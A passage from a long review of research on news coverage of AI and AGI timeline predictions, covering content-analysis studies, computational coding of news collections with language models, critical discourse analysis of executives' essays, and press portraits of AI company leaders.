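The Manchester summary reports no percentages, so its finding of "more critical" coverage cannot be compared directly with the 46% and 37% from the American newspapers. In another study of Folha, *Media Coverage of Artificial Intelligence*, Essenfelder and Ranieri analysed 104 articles from that newspaper and its rival O Globo. They judged the coverage superficial, with little diversity of opinion and little encouragement of debate. The two findings are compatible, because an article about AI and nuclear war may be critical in tone and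 still quote only one person and explain nothing.

### Why the studies disagree

Before these studies, the usual conclusion was that press coverage of AI was positive. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues of 30 published studies. They found a strong increase in coverage and, with some exceptions, "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". Economic framing means treating AI mainly as a matter of business, investment and growth.

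Nielsen draws on the review, along with other work, to argue that journalists often take claims about AI at face value. The review supports part of that argument. Its thirty studies mostly agree, which is good evidence about tone, though they aren't thirty independent tests if many examine the same few newspapers. But an article's tone doesn't show whether the reporter checked the claims in it, since a favourable article may rest on careful testing and a gloomy one may repeat a chief executive's warning word for word.

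Much of the disagreement comes from studies covering different years. The studies Nielsen discusses mostly cover the years before generative AI took off. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) recounts that Fast and Horvitz found 30 years of AI coverage in The New York Times consistently optimistic, with growing concern in later years about loss of control, ethics and jobs. *Ever heard of ethical AI?* (2022), which also summarizes early research, lists studies that found positive or ambivalent coverage and none that found AI portrayed as particularly negative. If journalists became more critical over the 2010s, as other work suggests, a review of that decade and a study of 2021 and 2022 could both be right. The few studies of coverage after ChatGPT have mixed findings. Vicsek and colleagues cite two that found more emphasis on risks than before and one that found positive coverage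 still dominant.

A study's findings on tone can depend on which newspaper it codes, even within a single year. In 2021 and 2022, positive articles outnumbered negative ones by two to one in The Wall Street Journal, while the opposite was true in The Washington Post. All three American newspapers are elite dailies with specialist technology reporters, so their caution is weak evidence about local papers, television or websites that rewrite other outlets' stories, which may be where most people come across a prediction about AGI. In Canada, according to Nielsen, researchers found that technology news tended to be optimistic, and that journalists covered AI more as business than as science and quoted very few critics.

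Researchers also mean different things by hype. Vicsek and colleagues define it narrowly, so an article that calmly praises a useful product is positive but not hype. Their results therefore hardly conflict with those of Brause and colleagues, because coverage can lean positive and still contain few superlatives. *Technological Hype and AI in Journalism* (2025) describes hype as a wave of rising expectations that disappointment often follows. Such a wave develops over time, so a coder can't find it in a single article. *AI Hype in Journalism* (2026), the introduction to a special issue of the journal Digital Journalism, defines hype more broadly, as a pervasive system that includes newsroom habits, algorithms and the promises of the technology elite. Sober articles could be part of such a system, so counting superlatives could never show that it was absent.

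A research question can also assume part of its answer. Vicsek and colleagues asked whether hype was present, whereas *AI Hype Through an African Lens* (2026), a study of the language of African online news, asks how the outlets produce and sustain hype, which assumes that they do. It also examines language that presents AI as an economic and technological necessity, which many coders working from the American codebook would probably have recorded only as an economic benefit.

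Finally, the studies differ in what coders count. Suppose one sentence in a 30-sentence article contains hype. A researcher who asks whether the article contains any hype will record a yes, one who asks what the article stresses will probably record a no, and one who codes sentences will record about 3%. In a real case of this kind, Vicsek and colleagues quote a New York Times book review by Kevin Roose as an example of both hype (AI "will change the world") and a stated limitation (current systems "can be clunky and erratic at times").

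Many studies of coverage since ChatGPT have used only headlines or parts of articles because there is so much to read. Headlines are a poor guide to whether a reporter questioned a claim, since the questions usually come further down. Pictures can mislead in the same way. *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, by Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues, analysed 818 images from AI articles in six German print outlets and found that people appeared more prominently than robots, despite some technologists' complaints that the press is obsessed with killer robots.

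Studies of AGI predictions would do better to code each prediction, together with whatever the reporter wrote about it, than the article as a whole. Altman's predicted date for AGI may take up one sentence of a long article about data centres, and a code for the article's overall tone would not show whether the reporter questioned that date in the next sentence.

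## Computer analysis of large news collections

Human coders can read a few hundred articles carefully, too few to compare many countries or follow coverage month by month. Software can sort hundreds of thousands. Researchers using it have found that North American newspapers draw more cautionary lessons about AI than English-language outlets in China, India and the Middle East, and that talk of danger grew after ChatGPT's release. Some of their findings depend heavily on which software they chose. None of these studies isolates claims about when AGI will arrive, though the same methods could be used to do so.

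### From keyword search to comparison

As in a source count, researchers search a database by keyword and discard articles that barely mention AI. Software then identifies a feature of each remaining article, such as its topic or tone. The researchers check a sample of the results against human judgement, then compare outlets, countries or periods. A mistake at any step affects the comparison.

The choice of keywords alone can change what a study finds. *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Reitis-Munstermann, Kotseva and colleagues, 2025), a report for the European Parliament, analysed 293,729 mainstream articles published between January 2022 and July 2025, using keywords translated into more than 30 languages. Most of the keywords refer to generative AI or language models, but the Greek list includes the ordinary phrase for "artificial intelligence". This probably explains why one of the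 main "generative AI" topics of May 2023 was Greece's use of AI to detect undeclared swimming pools.

Many articles that mention AI are about something else. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) searched the opinion pages of Swedish newspapers and found 318 articles, but kept only 74 after reading them all. Larger studies have to automate this step. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (Hernandes and Corsi, 2024) scored 7,514 articles by how prominent the phrase "artificial intelligence" was in each, then dropped those below the median score unless AI was in the title. This left 3,560 articles.

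Researchers have several ways to extract a feature:

- With a word list, software counts words that the researchers chose in advance, such as "risk" or "breakthrough".
- A topic model sorts articles into groups that share vocabulary, and researchers read some of each group to decide what it is about.
- A frame-semantic parser labels the kind of situation a sentence describes and the role each person or thing has in it.
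- A large language model answers a question about each article, such as whether it presents AI favourably.

Language models are the most flexible method because a researcher can ask them almost anything. They are also the hardest to check because their answers are difficult to trace back to particular words in the article.

### The moral of the story in four regions

In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used language models to extract the lesson that each news article implies, which they call its "story moral". They searched 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East for articles published between January 2022 and 9 September 2024 that mentioned "AI" or "artificial intelligence". The search found 48,201 articles, including false hits such as stories about Air India.

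They tested four filters on 100 hand-labelled articles. The best one used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to list each article's three central topics, and kept the article if AI was among them. It had an F1 score of 0.85, on a scale from 0 to 1 where wrongly keeping or wrongly dropping articles lowers the score.

The abstract describes the collection as 12,924 articles about AI, but according to the paper's counts for each outlet, only 8,924 are about AI. Piper and Pearman drew the other 4,000 at random from articles the filter had rejected, taking 1,000 from each region for comparison.

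GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a one-sentence moral for every article, reduced it to a few keywords, and labelled the tone positive, neutral or negative. Because a model's answer can change with the wording of the question, Piper and Pearman wrote eight versions of each prompt and picked one at random for each article. They counted a moral as cautionary if any of its keywords was on a list of 13, including "risk", "safety" and "responsibility". The list also includes "trust" and "justice", which can come from hopeful stories, but omits "greed" and "exploitation", two of the words most typical of North American coverage.

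| Share of articles with a negative tone | North America | Other three regions |
|---|---|---|
| Articles about AI | 33.1% | 12.8% to 14.7% |
| Comparison articles | 40.8% | 14.9% to 24.5% |

North American outlets were more negative than the others in both their AI articles and their comparison articles, but their AI articles were the less negative of the two. Piper and Pearman conclude that most of North America's cautious coverage of AI reflects a general habit of negative news. According to them, *Global news media coverage of artificial intelligence (AI)* (Ittefaq and colleagues, 2025), an earlier comparison of 12 countries, also found North American news relatively negative. That study used older methods, so the regional difference is less likely to be a quirk of GPT-4o and Gemini.

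The comparison articles are a less certain measure of the general mood of the news. They all came from a search for AI, so many probably mention it only in passing. In the prompts for tone that they published, Piper and Pearman also asked the models how each article represents AI, not how gloomy the article is. Models that followed that instruction strictly should have rated most passing mentions neutral. But the published coefficients imply that about 31% of North American comparison articles were rated neutral, compared with 42% of the AI articles. The models probably rated the overall mood of the story instead, which is what Piper and Pearman needed, but human readers would have to confirm this.

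### What controlling for tone can show

Cautionary lessons were 15.1 percentage points more common in North American AI articles than in those from other regions. When Piper and Pearman controlled for tone by comparing articles with the same tone label, the gap fell to 5.0 points.

Suppose newspapers A and B each publish 100 articles about AI, and 40 of A's are negative, compared with 20 of B's. In both newspapers, 90% of the negative articles and 40% of the others have a cautionary lesson, so A has 60 cautionary articles and B has 50. The ten-point gap disappears if a researcher compares the two newspapers' negative articles separately from their other articles.

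But this doesn't explain why A has more negative articles. Its reporters may be gloomy about everything or worried about AI in particular. The control narrows the gap in both cases, because a worried article about AI is usually a negative one. The fall from 15.1 to 5.0 points therefore shows only that caution and negative tone go together. The evidence that A's reporters are generally gloomy comes from the comparison articles, with the uncertainty already described. Piper and Pearman acknowledge that this kind of analysis cannot establish causes.

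The remaining gap doesn't depend on any single newspaper. It stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points when Piper and Pearman left out each one in turn. But with tone held constant, Middle Eastern coverage was about as cautionary as North American coverage, and only Chinese and Indian coverage still differed.

GPT-4o and Gemini often chose different keywords. Piper and Pearman ranked each model's keywords and compared the two lists using rank-biased overlap, a measure that gives most weight to the top of a list and runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The overlap was 0.32 for the top ten keywords and 0.40 for the top 100, which they describe as low to moderate agreement. Some of this disagreement is harmless, because different keywords, such as "responsibility" and "accountability", can both count as caution.

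Human annotators rated the keywords for 100 AI articles and judged 96% of GPT-4o's and 82% of Gemini's at least moderately relevant. This is a fairly weak test, because the annotators were judging keywords they had been shown, and several different lessons can seem to fit the same article. A more demanding test would have people write their own lesson first and then compare it with the model's.

The measured amount of caution also depended on the model. The published coefficients imply that Gemini labeled about 67% of North American AI articles as containing a cautionary lesson, while GPT-4o labeled about 49% of the same articles that way, a bigger difference than the one between regions. Neither percentage is therefore a reliable measure of caution in the North American press. The comparison between regions is more reliable because the adjusted gap appeared when each model's results were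 analyzed separately.

### Danger and minds after ChatGPT

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compares news coverage in the six months before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 with coverage in the six months after. Most earlier studies relied on newspapers such as The New York Times, so this one used 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, including the BBC, Fox News, the Daily Mail and The Times of India. It found an average of 132 AI articles a month before the release and 842 a month after. The analysis covered 49,120 sentences that mention AI.

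Their parser uses FrameNet, a database of semantic frames. A semantic frame is the kind of situation a word brings to mind, and is much narrower than a frame in Entman's sense. If a sentence reports that artists are warning against AI-generated images, the parser labels it "Warning", with the artists as the speaker and the images as the topic.

The share of articles with at least one danger-related frame rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. The "Warning" frame roughly tripled, but only from 0.08% to 0.23% of all frames. Two annotators coded 400 danger-related sentences by hand, half from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other's figures were 31% and 67.5%. Many of the later sentences were about concrete misuse, such as fraud or cheating in exams, but vague threats also became about twice as common.

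A count of danger frames includes articles that simply repeat other people's warnings, so a higher count does not necessarily mean that reporters are more sceptical. In March 2023, AI researchers and company chief executives signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing large language models, and Bruinsma and colleagues note that much media attention has since gone to fears of human extinction.

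Ryazanov and colleagues also found more frames for statements and leadership. They suggest that ChatGPT worsened industry's dominance of the debate, but they didn't check who was speaking, and the leadership frame covers presidents as well as chief executives.

One study comes closer to the subject of AGI predictions than the other computer studies here, because it counted articles that mention AGI. There were 15 before ChatGPT's release and 100 after, so readers became far more likely to come across the term, though its share of AI articles stayed at about 1.9%. The count did not separate articles that dismissed AGI from those that predicted it for 2030.

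Describing AI as having a mind may also make AGI seem closer. In *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, Nguyen and Wischnewski (2026) looked for such language in 18,032 AI articles that 15 outlets published from 2022 to 2024. Of these, 1,631 were mainly about language models, and 742 of those described a model as acting on its own. Only 144 went further and used words that imply a mind, such as "thinks". That is 8.8% of the articles about language models and 0.8% of the whole collection.

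The use of such words varied by outlet but not by region. The New York Times, the Straits Times and the news agency AFP used them more than expected. Nguyen and Wischnewski found that some writers were repeating a company's own account of its product, some wanted a convenient shorthand, and some were attacking the technology, for example by calling chatbots "bullshitters". Counting these words therefore doesn't measure how many reporters believe the hype. But explicit correction was rare, as only about 6% of sentences with a language model as their subject denied that it had agency.

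Ryazanov and colleagues found that the share of sentences presenting AI as a thinker or speaker fell after ChatGPT's release, from 3.2% to 2.3%. More than a fifth of the examples from before the release came from a single newspaper cliché, in which an image generator shows what it "thinks" a celebrity will look like in old age. The annotators agreed on only about 60% to 65% of these sentences, because the one trained in computer science read as ordinary technical language some phrases that the social scientist thought gave AI human qualities.

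In the collection studied by Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues, the only one here that extends into 2025, software labelled more articles positive than neutral or negative throughout the period, and less than 30% of all articles negative. This seems to conflict with the rise in danger language, but the software was largely measuring whether the business news was good. The positive headlines were mostly about start-ups that had won awards or attracted investment, and many negative ones were about companies that had gone bankrupt or couldn't raise money. Danger language can also become more prominent while most articles stay positive, because it started from a small share.

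### Product launches in the Brazilian press

Hernandes and Corsi offer some of the best evidence that coverage follows company announcements. They examined 13 Brazilian outlets from July 2023 to February 2024. Together, the outlets typically published 14 AI articles a day, but on 13 July 2023 they published 53, including 19 about Google launching its chatbot Bard in Brazil. The total was also unusually high on three other days. One was the day Nvidia's market value rose by $277 billion. The other two followed new rules from Brazil's electoral court on using AI in campaigns, so a public authority can evidently prompt as much coverage as a company.

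Fifteen of the 20 names that appeared most often were connected with large technology companies. Altman's name appeared 1,070 times, partly because OpenAI's board removed him in November 2023 and then reinstated him. Hernandes and Corsi also read the ten most typical articles on each topic and concluded that much of the coverage echoed product announcements.

To check their results, they sorted the articles with two topic models, an older one called LDA and a newer one called BERTopic.

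| Category | LDA | BERTopic |
|---|---|---|
| Economy and work | 1,574 (44%) | 556 (22%) |
| Society | 927 (26%) | 944 (37%) |
| Products | 818 (23%) | 647 (25%) |
| Culture | 223 (6%) | 402 (16%) |

BERTopic left about 1,000 articles unsorted, so its percentages cover only the rest. The share of articles about products is almost the same in both columns, so that finding is fairly solid. Society was the largest category in the BERTopic column, so Hernandes and Corsi's conclusion that coverage of AI at work dominated and societal concerns got little space is true only of the LDA column. Agreement between the two models was 0.45 on an index where 1 means identical sorting and 0 means no better than chance.

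### When the settings produce the finding

A researcher who uses a language model has to choose the model, the wording of the prompt and several technical settings. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested how often reasonable choices lead to a wrong conclusion. (The "hacking" in the title is statistical and has nothing to do with breaking into computers.)

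They collected 37 coding tasks from published social science, all with labels from people or another trusted source. Then they had 18 language models label the same texts. For each of 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, they ran the same statistical test on the original labels and on the model's. They treated the original result as correct and calculated

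error rate = ½ × (share of false findings where there was no difference + share of missed or reversed findings where there was one)

The error rate was about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest. It also varied by task, from 5% for recognising humour to more than 65% for some attempts to classify ideology or frames. Classifying ideology or frames is much closer than recognising humour to what researchers want to know about AI news.

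A dishonest researcher could distort the results far more. Baumann and colleagues tried different models and a handful of prompts, and could produce a "significant" difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where the original labels showed none. They could also reverse the direction of 68.3% of the real differences.

The models they tested, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, are well behind those of late 2026, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. But better models may not solve the problem, because a model's accuracy explained much less of the risk than the nature of the task did. The best predictor of a wrong conclusion was how close the result was to the usual threshold for statistical significance, and error rates approached 70% near that threshold. Piper and Pearman's regional differences are mostly far from it, and they varied both the model and the prompt, so their main comparison is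 less vulnerable than most.

Even a fairly accurate model can produce a false difference between two groups of articles if it makes more mistakes with one than the other. Suppose 30% of AI articles in each of two countries are cautionary, and a model correctly identifies 90% of them in both. It also wrongly labels some of the other articles as cautionary, 5% in the first country and 20% in the second, perhaps because reporters there write more dramatically. The model would then classify 30.5% of all AI articles as cautionary in the first country and 41% in the second.

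An overall accuracy score would hide this, so researchers should have people label a random sample from every outlet or country in the comparison and measure the model's errors separately for each. Ideally, they wouldn't see the model's answers before labeling, and their labels would need to agree well.

Baumann and colleagues found that 100 human labels alone protected better against false findings than 100,000 labels from a model. The rate of false findings was around 10% with the 100 human labels, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers simply mixed human and model labels. But such a small sample misses many real differences. Statistical corrections that combine human and model labels also reduce false findings, but they can raise the share of real differences that are missed by up to 60 percentage points. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their choice of model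 and prompt in advance and report every combination they try.

Coding articles by hand is sometimes better than using a language model. Bruinsma and colleagues briefly tried Google's Gemma on their Swedish articles, but found its classification of risks unreliable and coded the articles themselves.

### How to count timeline claims

To code each prediction separately, researchers would first have to find the predictions. Searching only for "AGI" could miss some, such as Amodei's forecast of AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks". The search should also include "superintelligence", "human-level" and the names of company leaders, combined with phrases that indicate a date. The researchers should then read a random sample of the AI articles that the search didn't return, to estimate how many predictions it missed.

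Coders would record the following for each claim, with the whole article in front of them:

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Speaker | Name and employer |
| Event | Exact words, and whether the article defines them |
| Date | Earliest and latest dates that fit the words |
| Confidence and conditions | As stated, or "none given" |
| Stake | Yes, if the article explains what the speaker stands to gain |
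| Past record | Yes, if the article mentions an earlier prediction by the speaker |
| Independent source | Yes, if someone without a stake discusses this prediction |
| Reporter's comment | Supports the claim, questions it or neither |

Some cases would need to be decided in advance. The Decoder's headline about Legg's forecast called him a DeepMind co-founder. An informed reader would infer from this that he has a stake, but the headline doesn't state it. Under the rule in the table, that description alone would not count.

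A language model could find likely passages, but people should check them, because timeline claims are rare. If 200 of 10,000 AI articles contain one, a model that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 3% of the other articles will produce 180 correct hits and 294 false ones. A small team can read all 474 and remove the false hits, which would otherwise make up most of the sample.

Researchers usually delete duplicate articles, and Ryazanov and colleagues removed 4,827. For timeline claims, it would be better to keep the duplicates and link each one to the original remark, because part of the question is how far a single prediction spreads. Researchers could then also check what outlets left out, such as how many reported Legg's 2028 date without the 50% probability he attached to it.

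## Close readings of how the press writes about AI's future

Coders can easily record whether an article quotes an independent source, but it is harder to write a coding rule for an unstated assumption, such as that AGI is coming and only the date is in doubt. Researchers who look for such assumptions usually read a few texts closely. Many use critical discourse analysis, which *Critical Discourse Analysis and Its Critics* (Breeze, 2011) describes as combining a political concern with power in society and an interest in how language helps to maintain that power.

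The linguist Norman Fairclough popularised the method in a 1989 book. In his version, the analyst first describes the wording and grammar, then works out how the writer produced the text and how readers might understand it, and finally asks why people write this way and how it relates to power. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) applied these three stages to essays by AI executives and investors.

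### Two headlines about one prediction

An analyst chooses texts by a stated rule and marks four things in each: who acts, how much certainty the verbs express, whom the writer credits with the claim, and what the writer takes for granted. The analyst then compares the results across texts.

Suppose the head of an AI company says during a funding round that it will have AGI by 2028. Here are two constructed headlines about that prediction, which no newspaper published:

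- Constructed headline A: "AGI will arrive by 2028"
- Constructed headline B: "AI chief seeking $10bn from investors predicts company will build AGI by 2028"

| | Headline A | Headline B |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Nobody, as AGI simply "arrives" | An executive predicts and a company builds |
| Certainty | A plain "will" | "Will", but as part of a prediction |
| Who gets the credit | Nobody | An executive who wants investors' money |
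| Taken for granted | AGI is a known thing and it is coming | AGI is a known thing |

Headline B is better, though it doesn't define AGI either. Changing its verb to "reveals" would present the prediction as fact again, because people can only reveal what is true, while "claims" would suggest doubt without giving a reason.

Real headlines are often somewhere in between. In March 2025, CNBC wrote that AI able to match humans at any task "will be here in five to 10 years", and attributed the prediction to Google DeepMind's chief executive only at the end. The New York Times used the headline "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming", in which "knows", like "reveals", treats the claim as true. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, cites both in its account of AGI talk.

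The Times headline was for a conversation between the columnist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, the Biden administration's former AI adviser. Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2025) quotes Klein as saying that person after person from AI labs and from government had been telling him, "It's really about to happen." Klein attributes the claim to other people, and readers can tell that some of them have a stake in it. But he doesn't name them, and the quoted sentence doesn't define "it" or identify who would make it happen.

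An analyst can easily read too much into such wording. Stubbs (1997), in *Whorf's Children*, gives the example of a passive verb with no agent, as in "jobs will be lost". A writer may use it to hide who is cutting the jobs, because the answer is obvious or irrelevant, or to save space. Headline A might also be short only to save space. An analyst can check by comparing it with how the newspaper reports other forecasts. If its editors write "AGI will arrive by 2028" but "Minister predicts inflation will fall by 2028", they are trusting AI executives more than ministers.

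### A pseudo-AGI in British news

J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen applied critical discourse analysis to British news in *What to expect when you're expecting robots*. In Nieman Lab's *How uncritical news coverage feeds the AI hype machine* (2024), Nielsen calls it a "more qualitative accompanying analysis" to their 2018 source count, so the articles presumably come from the same eight months and six outlets. Brennen's *Making Robots Public* (2019) lists those outlets as the Telegraph, the Mail, the Guardian, HuffPost, the BBC and the British edition of Wired.

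The three researchers examined a persistent expectation that AI will spread throughout society, and identified two techniques news outlets use to shape it. One is the choice of sources. A reporter who mostly quotes executives passes on their picture of the future, even if every quotation is accurate. The other is comparison. For example, a writer who likens a new program to a doctor or to electricity tells readers what to expect of it before it has done much.

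They argue that outlets using these techniques build the expectation of a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence", a collection of technologies that can together solve nearly any problem, even if no single one is general. The Reuters Institute noted that British coverage often presented AI products as competent solutions to public problems ranging from cancer and renewable energy to coffee delivery. Reporters call all these unrelated products "AI", so readers could easily come to think of AI as one thing that can do everything. Nieman Lab's *“AI” discourse as misinformation* similarly complains that journalists who write simply "AI" conflate AGI with generative AI.

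This expectation has no date, so it isn't a timeline claim. Still, readers who come to believe that AI can solve almost anything may find "AGI by 2028" less surprising. That is a guess about readers, and the study analyzes news content. The study also predates ChatGPT. In 2018 a cancer scanner and a coffee robot had little in common, whereas today a single model can write software, translate a contract and solve hard math problems. So the "pseudo" in the phrase fits current AI less well than it did then.

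### Deep hype and claims with a near date

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) examines much larger promises. "Deep hype" is a long-running pattern of promising to transform civilisation at some undefined point in the future, which hardly anyone can check now. Ordinary hype tends to gather around a particular product and fade when it disappoints, but deep hype can attract money and attention for much longer because its promises have no deadline. A good example is Hassabis's suggestion that if AGI cures terrible diseases and finds new energy sources, people will "travel to the stars and colonize the galaxy".

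According to this theory, nine kinds of uncertainty keep the hype going. Four are about the technology itself: what AGI is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and what it would be worth. The other five are about its consequences for government, the economy, relations between countries, human survival and ethics. Promoters fill these gaps with what Belsunces Gonçalves calls "sociotechnical fictions", imagined technologies that people treat almost as facts because they come with the authority of science and engineering.

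The evidence for this consists of statements and documents by people who promote or build AGI, including blog posts, interviews and Senate testimony. It includes no sample of newspaper articles, so it can't show whether reporters repeated or challenged the promises. Belsunces Gonçalves used ChatGPT to help find some of the material, and got at least one date wrong, placing the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause six days after a Senate hearing that took place in May.

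Timeline claims are a hard test for the theory because their dates eventually arrive. Altman's date for AGI, the end of 2026, is weeks away. In April 2024, Ars Technica reported Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human around the end of 2025, which has passed. Belsunces Gonçalves answers that promoters present AGI as near and distant at once, which keeps attention on an "ever-receding technological horizon".

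The paper's own list of predictions only partly fits that description, because Legg and Hassabis have not pushed their dates back. In 2011 Legg gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, and he gave the same estimate in December 2025. Hassabis said in June 2025 that AGI "will begin to happen in 2030", but by October 2026 he expected it within two to three years, which is slightly sooner.

A prediction with a near date can still be hard to check. In September 2024 Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, which could mean March 2030 (two thousand days) or June 2038 (five thousand). A month later Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 or much later, which hardly any outcome could contradict. A prediction is also hard to check when the event is undefined, because a speaker can announce that it has happened, as Huang has done for "many tasks".

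The term "deep hype" fits promises about what AGI will do for civilisation better than it fits predictions about when AGI will arrive. Reporters have some influence over which of the two they print, because they can ask speakers what would prove them wrong.

### The argument about inevitability

The AI Now Institute worries more about what these promises stop people from discussing than about whether anyone can check them. When companies say that AGI is close, and that if one of them doesn't build it another will, slowing down looks pointless. These claims also give governments an excuse not to regulate the AI that people already use, and a reason to help their own country's companies win the race.

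It is also hard to argue for spending money on anything other than AGI, because a machine that can solve every problem looks like a better investment than an attempt to solve one of them. The institute gives the example of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed worries about AI's harm to the climate. He reasoned that people aren't organized to work together on climate change, so AGI has the best chance of solving it. The institute points out that people who promoted earlier technical fixes at least had to explain how those fixes would work.

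The institute thinks the main winners are the few companies that already control the necessary data and computing power, since investors keep paying for more. It thinks warnings of catastrophe help these companies too, because such warnings also present AI as all-powerful and encourage a race with China. The losers include people who know a lot about their own work but little about AI. Nurses, for example, have fought for a say in how AI is used in patient care, but stories about AGI transforming work tend to treat workers as if they had no say in the change.

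*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) looks for the same inevitability in the wording of two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Altman describes a "path to the Intelligence Age", as if the destination existed before anyone decided to go there. He also reduces decades of research, investment and rivalry to three words, "deep learning worked". Barkett calls this a passive construction. The verb is actually active, but the sentence doesn't show anyone making a decision. Amodei presents AI as a faster way to reach liberal democracy, where he thinks humanity "was already headed".

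Both essays are the executives' own writing. There is less evidence about newspapers, though Magalhães and Smit found a sense of inevitability in three of them. *Expecting AGI*, a 2026 conference paper by Watters, sets out to identify which expectations of AGI American national newspapers printed, how often, and how these changed over time. Its summary already describes the press as presenting AGI as "urgent and inevitable", so it will matter how Watters treats articles that present it as neither.

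### Selective quotation and circular conclusions

Stubbs thinks many observations in critical discourse analysis are correct, but complains that analysts often quote short fragments without showing that these are typical. For example, an analyst who collected only the sentences hyping AI in The Washington Post could make the paper look like the most excited of the three newspapers Vicsek and colleagues studied, when it was the most critical.

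One remedy is to choose texts by a rule. Pérez-Urbina considered only book chapters, opinion pieces and blog posts of at least 750 words published since 2017. He found 32 and kept two by each of the seven writers who had written most substantially on the subject. Ten of the 14 texts combined a near-utopian future with the idea that technology is the main or inevitable driver of progress. But the writers' overall positions ranged from strong faith in technology to strong criticism of that faith. An analyst who read only the investor Marc Andreessen's two essays would have missed that range. For news, *Reframing Big Data and AI in News Media* (2026) combines close reading with topic modelling of English and Spanish articles from 2019 to 2024, which makes it harder to build a case on a few striking quotations.

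Circular reasoning is harder to fix. Stubbs cites critics who argue that analysts know from the start which political position they will find. Breeze reports Martyn Hammersley's related charge that the founders of the method took their political premises for granted.

Barkett's reading of risk is open to the objection that Amodei could hardly have written anything that would escape criticism. Under this reading, an executive who barely mentions risks sounds like a prophet, and one who discusses them at length is using "qualified acknowledgment", which absorbs the risks into an optimistic story. Barkett anticipates this objection and proposes testing whether an admission of uncertainty narrows the claims that follow.

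That is a sensible test, but two analysts can apply it differently. Barkett thinks Amodei's opening caveats don't narrow his claims. Pérez-Urbina coded the same essay as "Benign Techno-Optimism", a category in which substantial counterarguments temper the optimism. The passage about where humanity was headed gives this reading some support, since Amodei qualifies it with the words "If not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency".

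Turning the reading into numbers doesn't remove the theory from it. Pérez-Urbina scores each text by counting sentences per 1,000 words and giving double weight to the beliefs considered most central. Suppose a 2,000-word essay has six sentences that present technology as the engine of progress (weight 2) and four that overstress efficiency (weight 1). Those sentences contribute

(6/2 × 2) + (4/2 × 1) = 8

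points towards the "techno-supremacy" side, and the analyst subtracts the points for opposing views. Under the same scheme, refuting a concern about AI also counts towards techno-supremacy, whether or not the refutation is sound. An executive who corrects a false rumour would therefore score as slightly more doctrinaire.

Defenders of the method have replied that this is too much to expect of it. *Description and interpretation in critical discourse analysis* (1999), a response to one such critic, holds that analysts do not deal in "facts", that a text is open to several readings, and that a reading must be plausible. Both readings of Amodei's essay probably meet this modest standard. Breeze accepts that many studies take their premises for granted, but thinks better-grounded ones are still possible.

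Stubbs makes the more demanding proposal that analysts compare a text with ordinary usage in large collections of writing and find separate evidence of what readers believe. It is circular to infer people's beliefs from the language and then use those beliefs to show that the language is powerful. Barkett and Pérez-Urbina both accept this limit and make no claims about whether the essays persuaded anyone.

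### Whether AGI is still a fiction

Some of these readings also depend on a view about the technology itself, which close reading cannot establish. Belsunces Gonçalves writes that AGI functions as a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible". The AI Now Institute cites scholars who argue that large models cannot create anything and only compress or remix what people have already made. It regards tests such as FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, as narrow, and cites an early 2025 survey in which 76% of nearly 500 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

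Progress through 2026 has weakened much of this. AI systems have proved theorems that no mathematician had proved, and anyone who calls that remixing would have to say the same of most human mathematics. The survey result may hold up better, because the respondents could be right about scaling up the methods of early 2025 even if newer methods succeed. Legg also says that AGI in his sense has not arrived yet. But saying that AGI has not been built yet is a much weaker claim than saying it is not feasible, and an analyst reading a prediction can no longer assume that AGI is infeasible.

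The argument about inevitability is stronger, because something can be feasible without being inevitable. Human reproductive cloning, for instance, is probably feasible, but many countries ban it. If AGI is close, it matters more who builds it, how fast and under what rules. An analyst can therefore think 2028 is about right and still object to the sentence "AGI will arrive by 2028", because the wording implies that AGI will happen whatever people decide.

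## Portraits of the companies and their leaders

How reporters describe the people trying to build AGI matters partly because it can affect how readers judge their predictions. A reader who sees Sam Altman as a visionary will probably give his predictions more weight than one who sees him as a salesman. Recent coverage relies on a handful of stock portraits: the visionary founder, the responsible company with a reckless rival, the personal feud, the race, and the company under investigation. A long article may use several.

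### Time's "Architects of AI"

Time magazine named the "Architects of AI" its 2025 Person of the Year. Campbell (2025) wrote the cover story, *The Architects of AI Are TIME's 2025 Person of the Year*, with Andrew Chow and Billy Perrigo. It begins with Jensen Huang looking exhausted in a studio at Nvidia. Someone plays an Aerosmith song, Huang puts on his black leather jacket, and he "appears to transform". The writers mention his quick temper, but also his "visionary leadership", and say that he and other "tech titans" have "grabbed the wheel of history".

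Huang told Time in a 75-minute interview that AI would raise the world's annual output from $100 trillion to $500 trillion. The article and a photo caption both report this prediction without a date. At 3% growth a year, the world economy would reach five times its present size in about 54 years anyway. Doing so in ten years would require growth of more than 17% a year. The writers also quote an investor who calls the boom "a black hole" for capital, but this is a criticism of the spending and doesn't test Huang's prediction.

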